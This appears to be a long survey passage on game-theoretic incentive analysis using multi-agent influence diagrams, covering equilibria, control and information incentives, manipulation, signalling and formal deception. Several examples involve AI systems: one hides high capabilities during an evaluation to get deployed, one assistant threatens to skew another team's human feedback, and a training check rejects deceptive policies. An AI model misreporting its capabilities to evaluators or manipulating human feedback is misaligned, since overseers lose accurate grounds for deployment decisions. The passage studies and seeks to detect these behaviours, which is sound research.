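Some games have no Nash equilibrium in the behavioural policies described above, where an agent randomises separately at each decision. However, Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed policies. An agent with a mixed policy randomises once over complete plans, which lets it coordinate its decisions.

In an example that Hammond and colleagues adapt from earlier work, one agent makes two yes-or-no choices and cannot recall either one when making the other. It loses 2 if the choices differ. If they match, an opponent tries to guess whether both were yes or both were no. Suppose the agent loses 1 if the guess is correct and gains 1 if it is wrong, with the opposite payoffs for the opponent.

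The opponent can't always make the same guess in equilibrium, because the agent would exploit it and the opponent would then want to switch. It must therefore be indifferent, so two yeses must be as likely as two noes. If the agent says yes with probability p the first time and q the second, this means

$$pq = (1-p)(1-q), \quad\text{and therefore}\quad p + q = 1.$$

The choices then differ with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is at least 1/2. When the choices match, wins and losses cancel out on average, so the agent expects −1 at best. But it could expect at least 0 by always giving whichever matching pair the opponent guesses less often, so no behavioural policy for the agent is part of an equilibrium. Mixed policies do allow an equilibrium, in which the agent tosses one coin and uses the result for both choices, while the opponent guesses at random.

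An agent has perfect recall if, at each decision, it knows everything it previously observed and chose. Perfect recall guarantees an equilibrium in behavioural policies, but a weaker condition, sufficient recall, is enough. An agent has sufficient recall if strategic relevance among its own decisions contains no cycle. The agent in the guessing game lacks sufficient recall because the best rule for each of its choices depends on its rule for the other.

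If every agent has sufficient recall, the game has at least one subgame perfect equilibrium in behavioural policies. If any agent lacks it, there may be no subgame perfect equilibrium, even in mixed policies.

These conditions matter for software that handles related requests in separate sessions without shared memory. For games with forgetful agents, Fox uses mixed policies and two types of correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal coordinates the agents' actions.

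### Weaker standards of rationality

Nash equilibrium assumes that everybody responds optimally, which is a lot to ask of people using an AI system. Rationality relations, which list the acceptable rules for each decision, allow for weaker assumptions. For an agent i that settles for a good enough policy, the relation could be

$$r_D^{\varepsilon}(\pi_{-D}) = \Big\{\pi_D : \mathrm{EU}_i(\pi_D, \pi_{-D}) \;\geq\; \max_{\rho_D}\, \mathrm{EU}_i(\rho_D, \pi_{-D}) - \varepsilon\Big\}.$$

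Here π_{-D} contains all the other decision rules, and ε is how much expected utility the agent is willing to forgo. When ε is zero, the agent must choose a best response. Subgame perfection also fits this framework, as a relation that requires a best response in every subgame containing the decision.

In one profile, only hard-working people go to university and the firm hires only graduates. The firm can't do any better, but the worker could raise their expected utility from 2 to 3.5 by going to university regardless of temperament. The profile therefore becomes a rational outcome once the worker's ε is at least 1.5.

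Since each decision has its own relation, a modeller can assume that a recommender optimises exactly while its users do so only roughly. If a user clicks out of habit, the user's relation always returns the same rule, which reduces the model to the single-agent case. Hammond and colleagues note that a relation could describe an agent that minimises its own utility, so calling an outcome rational means only that it fits the modeller's assumptions. Looser assumptions typically admit more outcomes, so fewer conclusions hold in all of them.

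### Agents who disagree about the game

Weakening the rationality relation does not remove the assumption that every agent knows which game it is playing. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops this assumption by giving each agent beliefs about which MAID describes the situation, about what the others believe, and so on.

The main example is an AI system that misunderstands the purpose of an evaluation. The system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise, and it reports one or the other. A human then decides whether to deploy it. The human can see the true capabilities and is testing for honesty, gaining 1 from deploying an honest system and losing 5 from deploying a dishonest one. The AI system gains 1 if the human deploys it and loses 1 otherwise. It wrongly believes that the human sees only its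 report and is testing for dangerous capabilities, gaining 1 from deploying a weak system and losing 5 from deploying a strong one. It also believes the human shares this view of the game.

In the game the AI system believes it is playing, one equilibrium is for it always to report low capabilities and for the human to deploy it only after such a report. Deployment is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 to the human in that game. In the real game, a highly capable system that follows this policy gets caught, and the human doesn't deploy it. This combination of behaviour is plausible, but it is not a Nash equilibrium of either game.

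Game theorists usually handle differences in belief with a common prior, a single distribution over possible situations that all agents share and then update on their own information. That can't work here. If P_i^S(S′) is the probability that agent i gives to situation S′ when the true situation is S, a common prior p has to satisfy

$$p(S') = \sum_{S} P_i^{S}(S')\,p(S)$$

for every agent and every S′. The AI system gives the true situation probability zero in both situations, so the common prior must do the same. But the human is certain of it. An evaluator who insists on a common prior therefore can't represent this misunderstanding at all.

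Foxabbott and colleagues prove that a Nash equilibrium still exists when the game is finite and agents have perfect recall, but they argue that it is a poor prediction. Since the human is certain that the imagined game is not real, any behaviour there, even deciding at random, can be part of a best response. If the human does decide at random there, always reporting low is a best response for the AI system, and the two policies form an equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the system expects irrational behaviour from a human it believes to be rational.

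An alternative approach limits how many layers of belief the agents have and works out their decisions from the innermost layer outwards. Suppose the AI system thinks that the human expects honest reports and so would deploy it only after a report of low capabilities. The system then always reports low capabilities. The real human anticipates this and deploys the system only when the report is true.

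This seems a more sensible prediction, but it depends on the behaviour assumed in the innermost layer. If the AI system thought that the human expected random reports, the imagined human would learn nothing from them and would always deploy the system, for an expected gain of 0.4. The system would then have no reason to hide anything. Predicting how an AI system will behave under evaluation may therefore require evidence about what it thinks its evaluators expect.

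### All equilibria, some equilibria or a distribution

When a game has several equilibria, anyone making a claim about it has to specify which ones the claim covers. Hammond and colleagues treat the policy profile as a variable in the claim, so the claim can be about every equilibrium or at least one. One can also report bounds across the equilibria, such as 3.5 to 5 for the worker's expected utility in the job market example.

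The firm expects 0.5 in every equilibrium, but a degree improves a worker's chance of being hired only in some. If everybody goes to university, a degree raises the chance from at most 3/5 to 1. In the mixed equilibrium, it raises the chance from 4/5 to 1. If nobody goes, a degree doesn't improve the chance, because the firm already hires every non-graduate.

An assurance that a system has no incentive to manipulate its users should hold in every equilibrium that could plausibly arise, but one plausible equilibrium with that incentive is enough to justify a warning. If no equilibrium exists, an assurance about every equilibrium is trivially true and therefore uninformative, as in the guessing game with behavioural policies.

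Observations can narrow the set of possible equilibria. If a worker went to university, the equilibria in which nobody goes are ruled out, and that worker's expected utility is either 3.5 or 4. Working out which is more likely requires a probability distribution over equilibria. Suppose the three kinds were equally likely initially. All workers go to university in the first remaining kind and a quarter do in the second, so the first is now four times as likely as the second, and the worker's expected utility is 3.6. Game theory doesn't supply the initial probabilities, which have to come from evidence about how people and systems have behaved in similar situations.

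## Control and information incentives when other parties respond

In the job market, a degree improves a worker's chance of getting hired in some equilibria but not in others, so whether the worker has a reason to influence the firm's decision depends on the equilibrium as well as the diagram. The definition of a control incentive doesn't allow for this, because it assumes a single decision-maker.

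Hammond and colleagues propose extending the definition to games but leave the details to future work. Much depends on whether the other parties keep their decision rules fixed or adapt them. The definitions below for these two cases are natural but unpublished, and their results for the job market are illustrations.

### Holding the other parties' rules fixed

The simplest extension fixes everyone else's decision rules and treats their decisions as chance nodes. The original definition then applies because only one decision-maker remains. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) mention a similar technique in *Agent Incentives* for a single agent with several decisions. It assigns policies to the later decisions so that only one decision remains.

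Suppose agent i makes one decision, D, and the others follow the rules π^{-i}. Agent i has a fixed-rule control incentive on X if, for every best response ρ to those rules, there is some observation pa_D that occurs with positive probability and some alternative decision d such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{(\rho,\,\pi^{-i})}[\,U^i_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D\,] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{(\rho,\,\pi^{-i})}[\,U^i \mid \mathrm{pa}_D\,].$$

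Here U^i is the sum of agent i's own utilities, and X can be another party's decision. The other parties still react to what they observe, but they follow the same rules in the real and hypothetical cases.

In the job market, the path E → H → U_W runs from the worker's education through the firm's hiring decision to the worker's utility, so the graph admits a control incentive on hiring. Suppose the firm hires only graduates, and hires all of them. A hard-working worker's best response is to go to university, which gives them a payoff of 4. If they went but the firm treated them as a non-graduate, they would bear the cost of university without getting the job, and their payoff would be −1. The worker therefore has a control incentive on hiring.

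If the firm hires everybody, the worker stays at home and gets a payoff of 5. Treating the worker as a graduate would not change that payoff, so there is no control incentive. The arrows and payoffs are the same in both cases, and only the firm's rule has changed.

Hammond and colleagues use a similar reduction to analyse an assistance game, in which a robot helps a human without knowing the human's reward function. Both want to maximise the same rewards, but only the human observes them. In the example, the human has acted twice and the robot once, so the robot's second action is the only decision left. The graph admits a response incentive on the human's reward function, because that function affects the human's second action, which the robot sees. It also admits a control incentive on the next state of the world, which affects the reward.

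Both incentives seem desirable in a helper. But this analysis treats the human's actions as already taken, so it can't show whether a human who knows the robot is learning from them would act differently, perhaps by exaggerating a preference to make it clearer.

### Some rational outcomes or all of them

The fixed-rule definition gives an answer for each rational outcome of a game. Hammond and colleagues suggest asking whether an agent has an incentive in at least one rational outcome, or in all the outcomes that satisfy a particular equilibrium refinement. The table applies the fixed-rule definition to four Nash equilibria of the job market. "Switched payoff" is what the worker would get if they made the same choice about university but the firm treated them as though they had made the other one.

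| Equilibrium | Worker considered | Actual payoff | Switched payoff | Control incentive on hiring? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody goes; the firm would hire anyone | Either kind | 5 | 5 | No |
| Nobody goes; the firm would reject graduates | Either kind | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| Half of the hard-working go | Lazy | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| Everybody goes; the firm would reject non-graduates | Hard-working | 4 | −1 | Yes |

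The worker therefore has the incentive in some Nash equilibria but not all. The worker lacks it only when the firm would hire everyone, with or without a degree.

The first two rows would look identical to an observer, because in both nobody goes to university and everybody gets a job. They differ only in how the firm would treat a graduate, and no graduates ever apply. Watching the market run normally would therefore not reveal whether the incentive exists. An experimenter could find out by secretly sending a few workers to university, which is a post-policy intervention.

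In the third row, the lazy worker would like a graduate's chance of getting hired without having to get a degree. The inequality holds, but the worker stays at home and doesn't try to improve that chance. *The Reasons that Agents Act* distinguishes control incentives from intentions for cases like this. An intention is about why an agent chose its policy, while a control incentive is about whether an optimal policy would gain or lose from separate control of the variable.

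The single-agent graphical criterion partly applies when there are several agents. If agent i has only one decision, and no directed path runs from that decision through X to any of agent i's utility nodes, then agent i has no fixed-rule incentive on X, whatever rules the other agents follow. It therefore has no such incentive in any rational outcome.

If there is such a path, some game with that graph has the incentive in at least one Nash equilibrium. In one such game, the other agents have constant utilities, so any rule is a best response for them, and every variable along the path copies the one before it, as in the single-agent proof.

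However, a path is not enough to make the incentive possible in every equilibrium. Suppose the firm's payoff depended only on whether it hired someone, not on whom. The path from education through hiring to the worker's utility would remain, but the firm would have no use for information about education. Whatever the payoffs, there would then be an equilibrium in which the firm ignored education and the worker had no control incentive on hiring. A graphical test for incentives that hold in every equilibrium would also have to check whether the other party has any use for what it observes.

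### Letting the others adapt

If the other parties learn about a change in one agent's policy, they may change their own decision rules. The ordinary diagram has no arrows for this kind of influence, so representing it requires the mechanised graph.

Consider two parties, i and j. Let R(ρ) be the set of rules that would be rational for j if j knew that i was following ρ. Suppose that i chooses π^i in the expectation that j will adapt to it, and that j responds with π^j. Then i has an adaptive control incentive on j's rule if there is some alternative policy ρ such that, for every rule σ in R(ρ),

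$$\mathrm{EU}_i(\pi^i, \sigma) \;\neq\; \mathrm{EU}_i(\pi^i, \pi^j).$$

This resembles the original definition, except that the hypothetical change is to a rule instead of a single action. Agent i behaves as it actually does, while agent j behaves as though i were following the rule ρ.

The worker has this incentive even in the equilibrium where the firm would hire anyone. Nobody goes to university in that equilibrium, and each worker gets 5, which is the most a worker can get. If the firm had instead expected only hard-working people to go, it would have rejected everyone without a degree, and workers who stayed at home would have got 0. The worker therefore benefits from the firm's belief that a missing degree is no sign of laziness, although the worker has no incentive under the fixed-rule definition.

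The definition requires a difference for every σ because R(ρ) may contain several rules. For example, if the firm expected everybody to go to university, it would not expect to meet any non-graduates, so any rule for them would be rational. Workers who stayed at home could then get anything from 0 to 5, and we could not conclude anything from the comparison.

Fox discusses two ways to settle which rules agents would follow in such a hypothetical. The simpler way is to work out every decision rule again after the change. The other takes more work but keeps as much as possible of what we know about the actual outcome, because it finds new rules only for groups of interdependent decisions whose set of rational responses has changed.

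Adaptive incentives also depend on whom the node represents. If "the worker" stands for one applicant among thousands, that person's policy will not change the firm's rule. The definition suits parties whose behaviour others notice and plan around, such as a large employer or a recommender with millions of users.

### Influence through predictability

A party can influence another's decision rule simply because the other party knows its policy. The firm in the job market can influence education this way, even though hiring happens after education and no arrow runs from hiring to education.

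Suppose the firm announces, before anyone decides about university, that it will hire every graduate and 61% of non-graduates, and suppose that workers believe it. A hard-working worker gets 4 by going to university and 3.05 on average by staying at home, so they go. A lazy worker gets 3 by going and 3.05 by staying at home, so they stay. The firm's expected utility is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 3 \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.61\times 2 \;=\; 0.89,$$

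compared with 0.5 in every Nash equilibrium.

If the firm kept this hiring rule but workers behaved as though it would hire everybody, nobody would go to university. The firm would then hire 61% of all applicants without being able to tell them apart, and its expected utility would be 0.11. The firm therefore has an adaptive control incentive on the worker's education rule. In the mechanised graph, the firm's rule influences the worker's rule, which influences education, then the firm's hiring decision, and then its utility (Π_H → Π_E → E → H → U_F).

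The announced rule is not part of a Nash equilibrium. Once workers have chosen whether to go to university, the firm knows that every non-graduate is lazy and would rather reject them all. If workers expected this, the lazy ones would go to university too. The firm therefore benefits only if it can commit to its rule. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) uses causal games to represent this kind of commitment, where an agent gains an advantage by binding itself to a policy before the game begins. An automated hiring system might make the commitment more believable if applicants could inspect its rule and the firm could not easily change it.

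If the firm could dictate who went to university, it would send only hard-working people and hire only graduates, for an expected utility of 1.5. Its equilibrium payoff is 0.5, so the value of control over education is 1. By committing to the announced rule, the firm gains 0.39 of this without controlling anyone's education directly.

A recommender that reliably promotes angry posts could have a similar effect on the people who write them. They write each post before the system ranks it, so no arrow runs from the ranking to the writing of that post. They might still write more angry posts because they know the system promotes them.

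### Response incentives in a game

In the single-agent case, a decision-maker has a response incentive on a variable if every optimal policy responds to it. In a game, "every optimal policy" could mean every best response to the others' fixed rules or the policy the agent follows in each rational outcome, and whether the agent has a response incentive can depend on which meaning is used.

The graph admits a response incentive for the firm on temperament, which the firm can't see but which can affect education. On the best-response reading, however, the firm has no such incentive in any Nash equilibrium. Hiring everybody is a best response for the firm in every equilibrium, so its expected utility is always 0.5, and a firm that hires everybody responds to neither education nor temperament.

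In the equilibrium where half of the hard-working people go to university, however, the firm hires every graduate and four in five non-graduates. Changing a worker's temperament can therefore change their education, and with it whether they get hired. If the firm hired everybody, it would lose nothing immediately, but workers would no longer have a reason to get a degree, so the equilibrium would no longer hold.

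The best-response reading seems better suited to asking whether the firm needs to treat people differently, while the other reading is better for predicting whether it will. A fairness auditor would probably want to know the firm's actual rule, particularly if the variable were race instead of temperament.

### When information hurts its owner

Free information can't lower an agent's best expected utility when the other parties' rules are fixed, because the agent can ignore it. It can do so if the others know about the information and adapt.

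Suppose a seller has a car that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good car is worth 10 to the buyer and 8 to the seller, while a bad one is worth 2 to the buyer and nothing to the seller. The price is fixed at 5. The seller decides whether to offer the car, and the buyer, who can't tell its quality, decides whether to accept. The seller's payoff is the price if the car sells and its value to the seller if it doesn't. A buyer who accepts gets the car's value to them minus the price.

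| What the seller knows | What happens | Seller's expected payoff | Buyer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the quality | The car sells | 5 | 1 |
| The quality, without the buyer's knowledge | The car sells only if it is bad | 6.5 | −1.5 |
| The quality, and the buyer knows this | No sale | 4 | 0 |

An uninformed seller values the car at 4 on average, so they are willing to sell it for 5. The buyer values it at 6 on average and accepts. (There is also a Nash equilibrium in which the seller makes no offer because the buyer would refuse, but subgame perfection removes it.)

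An informed seller would keep a good car and sell a bad one. If the buyer doesn't know that the seller is informed, the seller gets 8 half the time and 5 the other half. If the buyer does know, they take any offer as a sign that the car is bad, and they refuse to pay 5 for a car worth 2 to them. The seller then keeps the car, which is worth 4 to the seller on average. Compared with the 5 that an uninformed seller gets, the information is worth 1.5 to the seller if the buyer doesn't know the seller has it and −1 if the buyer does.

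The diagram helps to explain the loss. Giving the seller information adds an arrow from the car's quality to the seller's offer. The offer becomes a collider between quality and the seller's decision rule, and the buyer observes it, so the seller's rule becomes relevant to the buyer. Before the change, the buyer could learn nothing about quality from an offer, whatever rule the seller followed, so the buyer didn't need to know the rule. An informed seller could recover the payoff of 5 by committing to offer the car regardless of its quality, but only if the buyer believed the commitment.

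The secret case is partly pre-policy and partly post-policy, because the seller adapts to the new information and the buyer doesn't. Mishra and colleagues extend causal games to interventions that only some of the agents can see. They build every intervention from four basic operations: fixing an ordinary variable, fixing a mechanism, adding a variable and removing one. They prove that these are enough to represent any causal intervention in a game.

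Hammond and colleagues attribute the possibility of negative value to a 1976 paper by Jean-Pierre Ponssard on the value of information in competitive situations. They add that, as in the car example, the value can be negative only if other agents are aware of the information gain.

Information can help a player in a game even when everyone knows the player has it. If the firm in the job market could see the worker's temperament, it would hire only hard-working people and its expected utility would rise from 0.5 to 1.5. A degree would no longer help anyone get hired, so nobody would go to university. The worker's expected utility would be 2.5, lower than in any of the original equilibria.

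Seeing education, by contrast, is worth nothing to the firm in any Nash equilibrium, because the firm could get the same 0.5 by hiring everyone without looking. If the firm can commit to the 61% rule, seeing education is worth 0.39. The value of information can therefore depend on whether the party receiving it can credibly commit to how it will use it.

*Subsidy Design for Better Social Outcomes* (Balcan, Pozzi and Sharma, 2024) studies agents who avoid free information for strategic reasons. In one of its games, each agent owns a component of a shared system and can pay to repair it. Everyone bears a large cost if the system fails. Inspecting a component is free and everyone learns the result, but an agent may oppose an inspection that could leave them paying for more repairs.

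They define the value of information to an agent as its expected cost in an equilibrium before the inspection minus its expected cost in an equilibrium afterwards. Since there may be several equilibria, they take the worst case over all such pairs. This definition makes explicit that the value depends on the equilibria, but the value can be negative for reasons other than the strategic harm in the car example.

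One reason is that the information can be bad news. Suppose a lone owner has a component that is broken with probability 0.1. A repair costs 3 and a failure costs 10, so without an inspection the owner does nothing and expects to lose 1. If an inspection finds that the component is broken, the owner pays 3 to repair it, which is 2 more than the expected loss, so the value of the information is −2. On average, though, inspections reduce the owner's cost from 1 to 0.3.

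The other reason is a change of equilibrium unrelated to the information. If everyone in the job market learned an irrelevant fact, the worst-case comparison for the worker would be between a payoff of 5 before and 3.5 after. Isolating the strategic effect would require averaging over the possible findings and justifying the choice of equilibria to compare.

### Published results for several agents

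Researchers still use the graphical criteria that Everitt and colleagues proved, which cover one agent with one decision. *MONA* (2025) presents Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a training method that aims to prevent a system from exploiting its reward over several steps. The paper applies the control incentive criterion to each action separately and proves that the system has a control incentive on the current step's state and rewards, including a reward for approval, but not on later states or rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has control incentives on all of them. This result would not cover an overseer who changed what they approved after learning how the system behaved, because that change would run through the overseer's decision rule.

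Even with a single agent, the theory is less settled for several decisions than for one. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024) is part of the ongoing work on problems with several decisions.

The published graphical results for several agents concern relevance. In addition to Koller and Milch's test, there is a test that Hammond and colleagues prove for agents who play best responses to one another. It applies to any decision that can affect its owner's utility. A variable's mechanism is relevant to the decision rule if information can pass from the mechanism to what the owner observes, or if, given the decision and those observations, information can pass from the mechanism to one of the owner's utility nodes downstream of the decision. This test has the same guarantee as Koller and Milch's.

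This result can help rule out adaptive influence. If no chain of relevance leads from one party's decision rule to another's, changing the first party's rule cannot alter the second party's best responses. But a chain means only that the second party's rule might change. A criterion for adaptive control incentives would also have to cover whether that change would affect the first party's utility.

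Hammond and colleagues said that extending the incentive definitions to several agents and several decisions was their priority for future work and "by no means trivial". Fox's thesis, completed the following year, develops the theory of forgetful agents, interventions and counterfactuals, but has no chapter on incentive criteria for several agents. Someone may still have proved one. Mishra and colleagues, for example, cite work on the closely related problem of agents' incentives to manipulate human feedback when several agents are learning rewards.

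## Manipulation, signalling and deception between parties

A party can often influence another party's decision in several ways. The seller of a used car could cut the price, describe the car truthfully or lie about it. All three work through the buyer's decision, so we can't predict from a control incentive on that decision which one the seller will use. To distinguish them, we have to know whether the influence changes the buyer's payoffs or only the buyer's beliefs, and whether those beliefs are true.

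### Four reasoning patterns

Pfeffer and Gal (2007), in *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, asked what must be true of a MAID for an agent to care which action it takes, and found four patterns of paths that can give it a reason to care. Antos and Pfeffer (2012), in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, describe graph searches that detect each pattern.

A decision has a direct effect if a directed path runs from it to one of its owner's utility nodes without passing through another decision. In the job market, going to university lowers a hard-working worker's utility by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2, whatever the firm does.

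Manipulation requires three paths. One runs from the first party's decision to the second party's decision, and another runs from there to the first party's utility. The third runs from the first party's decision to the second party's utility without passing through the second party's decision. Fox's variant of the job market, where the firm cares about degrees but not temperament, has all three. By going to university, the worker makes hiring more profitable for the firm, and the firm's decision then affects the worker's utility.

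Signalling also requires the first party's decision to affect the second party's, and the second party's decision to affect the first party's utility, but the first party passes on information instead of changing payoffs. Some ancestor of the first party's decision must be linked to both parties' utilities, and the second party's other observations must not block the ancestor's link to the second party's utility. In the original job market, that ancestor is temperament. A degree can change what the firm infers about the worker without making the worker more valuable to the firm.

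In revealing or denying, the first party controls whether the second party gets some information, even if the first party doesn't have it. Suppose a seller who doesn't know a car's quality decides whether to let the buyer's mechanic inspect it. The mechanic's report is a collider because both the seller's decision and the car's quality affect it. Reading the report opens a path from the seller's decision to the buyer's utility. With the payoffs from the earlier car example, the seller would refuse the inspection, because the buyer pays 5 without a report but takes only good cars with an accurate one, which makes an offer worth 2.5 to the seller on average.

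A player can also benefit from revealing information. In an example from *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), a cautious player compares the worst payoff that could follow from each move. The other player gets a payoff of 3 instead of 2 by revealing information that changes this comparison.

### Decisions that fit no pattern

Pfeffer and Gal prove that the four patterns cover every case in which an agent cares about its decision, provided that all agents play "well-distinguishing" strategies. An agent playing such a strategy does not vary its action with information that does not affect its utility. If a decision fits none of the patterns, the agent making it expects the same utility from every action, whatever it observes. Conversely, if a decision fits a pattern, some choice of probabilities and payoffs makes the agent care about it.

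Software can use this result to simplify a game by replacing a decision that fits no pattern with a random choice, deleting its information links and rechecking the remaining decisions. This always preserves at least one Nash equilibrium, but may remove others.

*Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2008) gives an example with three players and a card that is high, middle or low. Players A and C see the card and each announce a value, and B then guesses. B wins $30 for a correct guess. Whatever the card is, A wins $10 if B guesses high, $5 if B guesses middle and $1 if B guesses low. C wins $30 if B's guess differs from C's announcement. Since A always wants B to guess high, B learns nothing from A's announcement, and the paper's algorithm removes A's decision.

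But there is also an equilibrium in which A always announces high, B always believes A, and C announces middle or low. B is right a third of the time, which is no worse than guessing at random. A gets $10 instead of an average of $5.33, and C gets $30 instead of $20. (These figures follow from the stated payoffs; the paper's averages differ, apparently because of arithmetic errors.) A has a reason to announce high only because B reacts to a useless message, which the theorem assumes nobody does. That assumption seems risky when the second party is a person looking at an advertisement.

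The patterns can be useful even when nobody knows the exact payoffs. In *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games*, Antos and Pfeffer (2011) consider an intelligence agency that may contain two infiltrators. An investigator can look for agents whose reports fit the manipulation, signalling or revealing patterns. These agents have a possible reason to falsify information, and the pattern shows which variable they might falsify.

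### Honest advice and the everyday word

The manipulation pattern is much broader than the everyday meaning of "manipulation" and includes an employer openly offering a bonus that a worker is glad to accept. But there is no agreed everyday definition to replace it with. Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, describes the usual division in bioethics, where manipulation means any influence between rational persuasion and irresistible threats. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, argues that philosophers still lack a broad theory of what the word means and when manipulation is wrong.

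Honest advice usually does not fit the manipulation pattern. Suppose a doctor knows a patient's test result, wants the patient to recover and truthfully recommends an operation. The recommendation affects the patient's health only through the patient's decision, so one of the paths the pattern requires is missing. The advice is signalling, because the doctor knows something that matters to both of them. If the doctor also offered a free taxi to the hospital, the offer would change the patient's payoffs directly and count as manipulation, though few people would object to it.

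A lie can have the same diagram as honest advice. If the doctor also earned a fee for operating and exaggerated the test result to get it, the arrows would be the same as before. The patterns therefore show how one party influences another, but not whether the influence is honest. A definition of deception also has to cover what the parties intend and believe.

### Intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, base their definition on a simple test. If an outcome were guaranteed anyway, would the agent still have a reason to act as it did? Let a be the agent's action, u its utility and REF(a) a reference set of alternative actions. The agent intends to affect a set of variables O if O is part of some set O′ for which

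$$\mathbb{E}[u(a)] \;\leq\; \max_{a' \in \mathrm{REF}(a)} \mathbb{E}\big[u(a') \text{ with } O' \text{ fixed as under } a\big],$$

and no smaller set contained in O′ satisfies the inequality.

In one example, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are about to have lunch. When Louis wants only Rufus dead, he would have no reason to plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, but he would still plant it if Sibella were. He therefore intends to affect only whether Rufus dies. When he wants both dead, he would still have a reason to plant the bomb unless both deaths were already guaranteed, which is why the definition uses sets of variables.

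An agent intends a particular outcome of a variable only if it intends to affect that variable and the outcome is the best of those it considers possible. A surgeon who performs a risky operation on a cancer patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the operation fails and the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* identifies a problem with this last step. Suppose a recommender gets its highest utility when users fall asleep with the app running, but it can't cause them to fall asleep. Under the 2018 definition, the only viewing it intends is by users who fall asleep. The revised definition applies to each set of circumstances separately and excludes outcomes that would have happened whatever the agent did. This definition has the same graphical criterion as a control incentive.

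An agent can have a control incentive without a matching intention, as with the lazy worker in the job market and the recommender in Model A. If the user were going to be agitated anyway, neutral posts would earn only 6 clicks instead of 14, so the recommender would still choose polarising ones. If the 14 clicks were guaranteed, it would have no reason to prefer either kind of post. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, it therefore intends the clicks but not the agitation. It still has a control incentive on the user's preferences, which an auditor who looked only for intended effects would miss.

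### Deception in a signalling game

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition of deception that Ward developed with other colleagues. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the proposition, and S does not believe it. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false.

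In one example, S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. S knows which, and chooses whether to defend or retreat. T sees only this choice and decides whether to attack. S gets 2 if T doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. T gets 1 for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise.

In one equilibrium, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. When S is weak, all three conditions hold:

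- If T were certain not to attack, a weak S could retreat and get 3 instead of 2. S therefore intends to prevent the attack.
- T doesn't attack, just as if it had seen that S was strong, and it would have attacked had it seen that S was weak. T therefore falsely believes that S is strong.
- S does not believe that it is strong, because it would defend either way.

This policy raises S's expected utility from 2.8 to 2.9 and lowers T's from 1 to 0.9, compared with a policy where S always reveals its type by retreating when weak.

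Sahbane and colleagues turned the definition into an automatic check and used it to reject deceptive policies during training. In this game and one other, S learned a deceptive policy without the check and the best honest policy with it. The check tries every possible situation, which is feasible in such small games but might not be in realistic ones.

In 2024, *The Reasons that Agents Act* applied a behavioural test of intention to the language model GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call emergency services and not treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended a 325-milligram tablet. The change suggests that its first answer was intended to get the user to seek help. In another test, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user mentioned a banana,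 but not when the user mentioned an apple. These were individual demonstrations of intention, so they don't show how often the model behaves this way or whether it deceives people.

### Influencing another assistant's feedback

An assistant that learns its objective from people may be able to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) analyses this problem for a single agent. The safe case is an "uninfluenceable" learning process, in which the reward function depends only on the environment and the agent can't change it.

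With several assistants, one may gain by influencing the feedback that another learns from. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, illustrate this with two teams, each made up of a human and an AI assistant. The humans want different mixes of two vaccines. If N₁ and N₂ are the numbers produced, team j's reward is

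$$R_j = \theta_j N_1 + (1-\theta_j) N_2.$$

Each human knows their own θ, and the assistants have to infer it from what the humans say. The assistants then make either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each. One assistant can commit to a threat to destroy all the vaccines, in which case the other team's human does best by giving in and withholding honest feedback. That human's assistant then learns a different reward and changes what it makes, which benefits the team that made the threat.

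The threat works only because the second assistant learns from a human whom the first can influence, and because the first team cares what the second assistant makes. The influence must also be worth more to the first assistant than finding out what the human would otherwise have said. Ward and colleagues propose to address this last condition by having each assistant assume that all humans want similar things, so that the other human's honest answer is also evidence about its own human's preferences.

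In the example, this works if the assistant assumes that the two humans' values of θ differ by at most 1/18. If they prefer different vaccines, their values are on opposite sides of 1/2, so neither can put a weight of more than 1/2 + 1/18 = 5/9 on their favourite. Ninety vaccines of that type are then worth at most 50 to them, and the mixed batch is worth 50 to anyone. The assistant should therefore make the mixed batch if it learns that the other human disagrees.

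The assumption may be false, and Ward and colleagues note that it could also encourage an assistant to interrogate people for information. Commenting on Ward's (2022) informal summary, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that the solution is temporary, because an assistant that has learned all it can about its reward no longer needs honest answers. Ward replies that keeping the assistant uncertain for longer might help, but doesn't fully endorse the proposal.

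The summary also defines a manipulation incentive as an incentive to influence another party's action in a way that lowers their utility. Honest advice that helps its recipient does not count. But Shah argues that almost any communication to a group would count, because it is likely to leave somebody worse off. For example, an accurate traffic warning will send a few drivers down a slower road. Judging the effect on each person separately doesn't solve this problem, because those drivers do lose time.

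### Objections to the definitions

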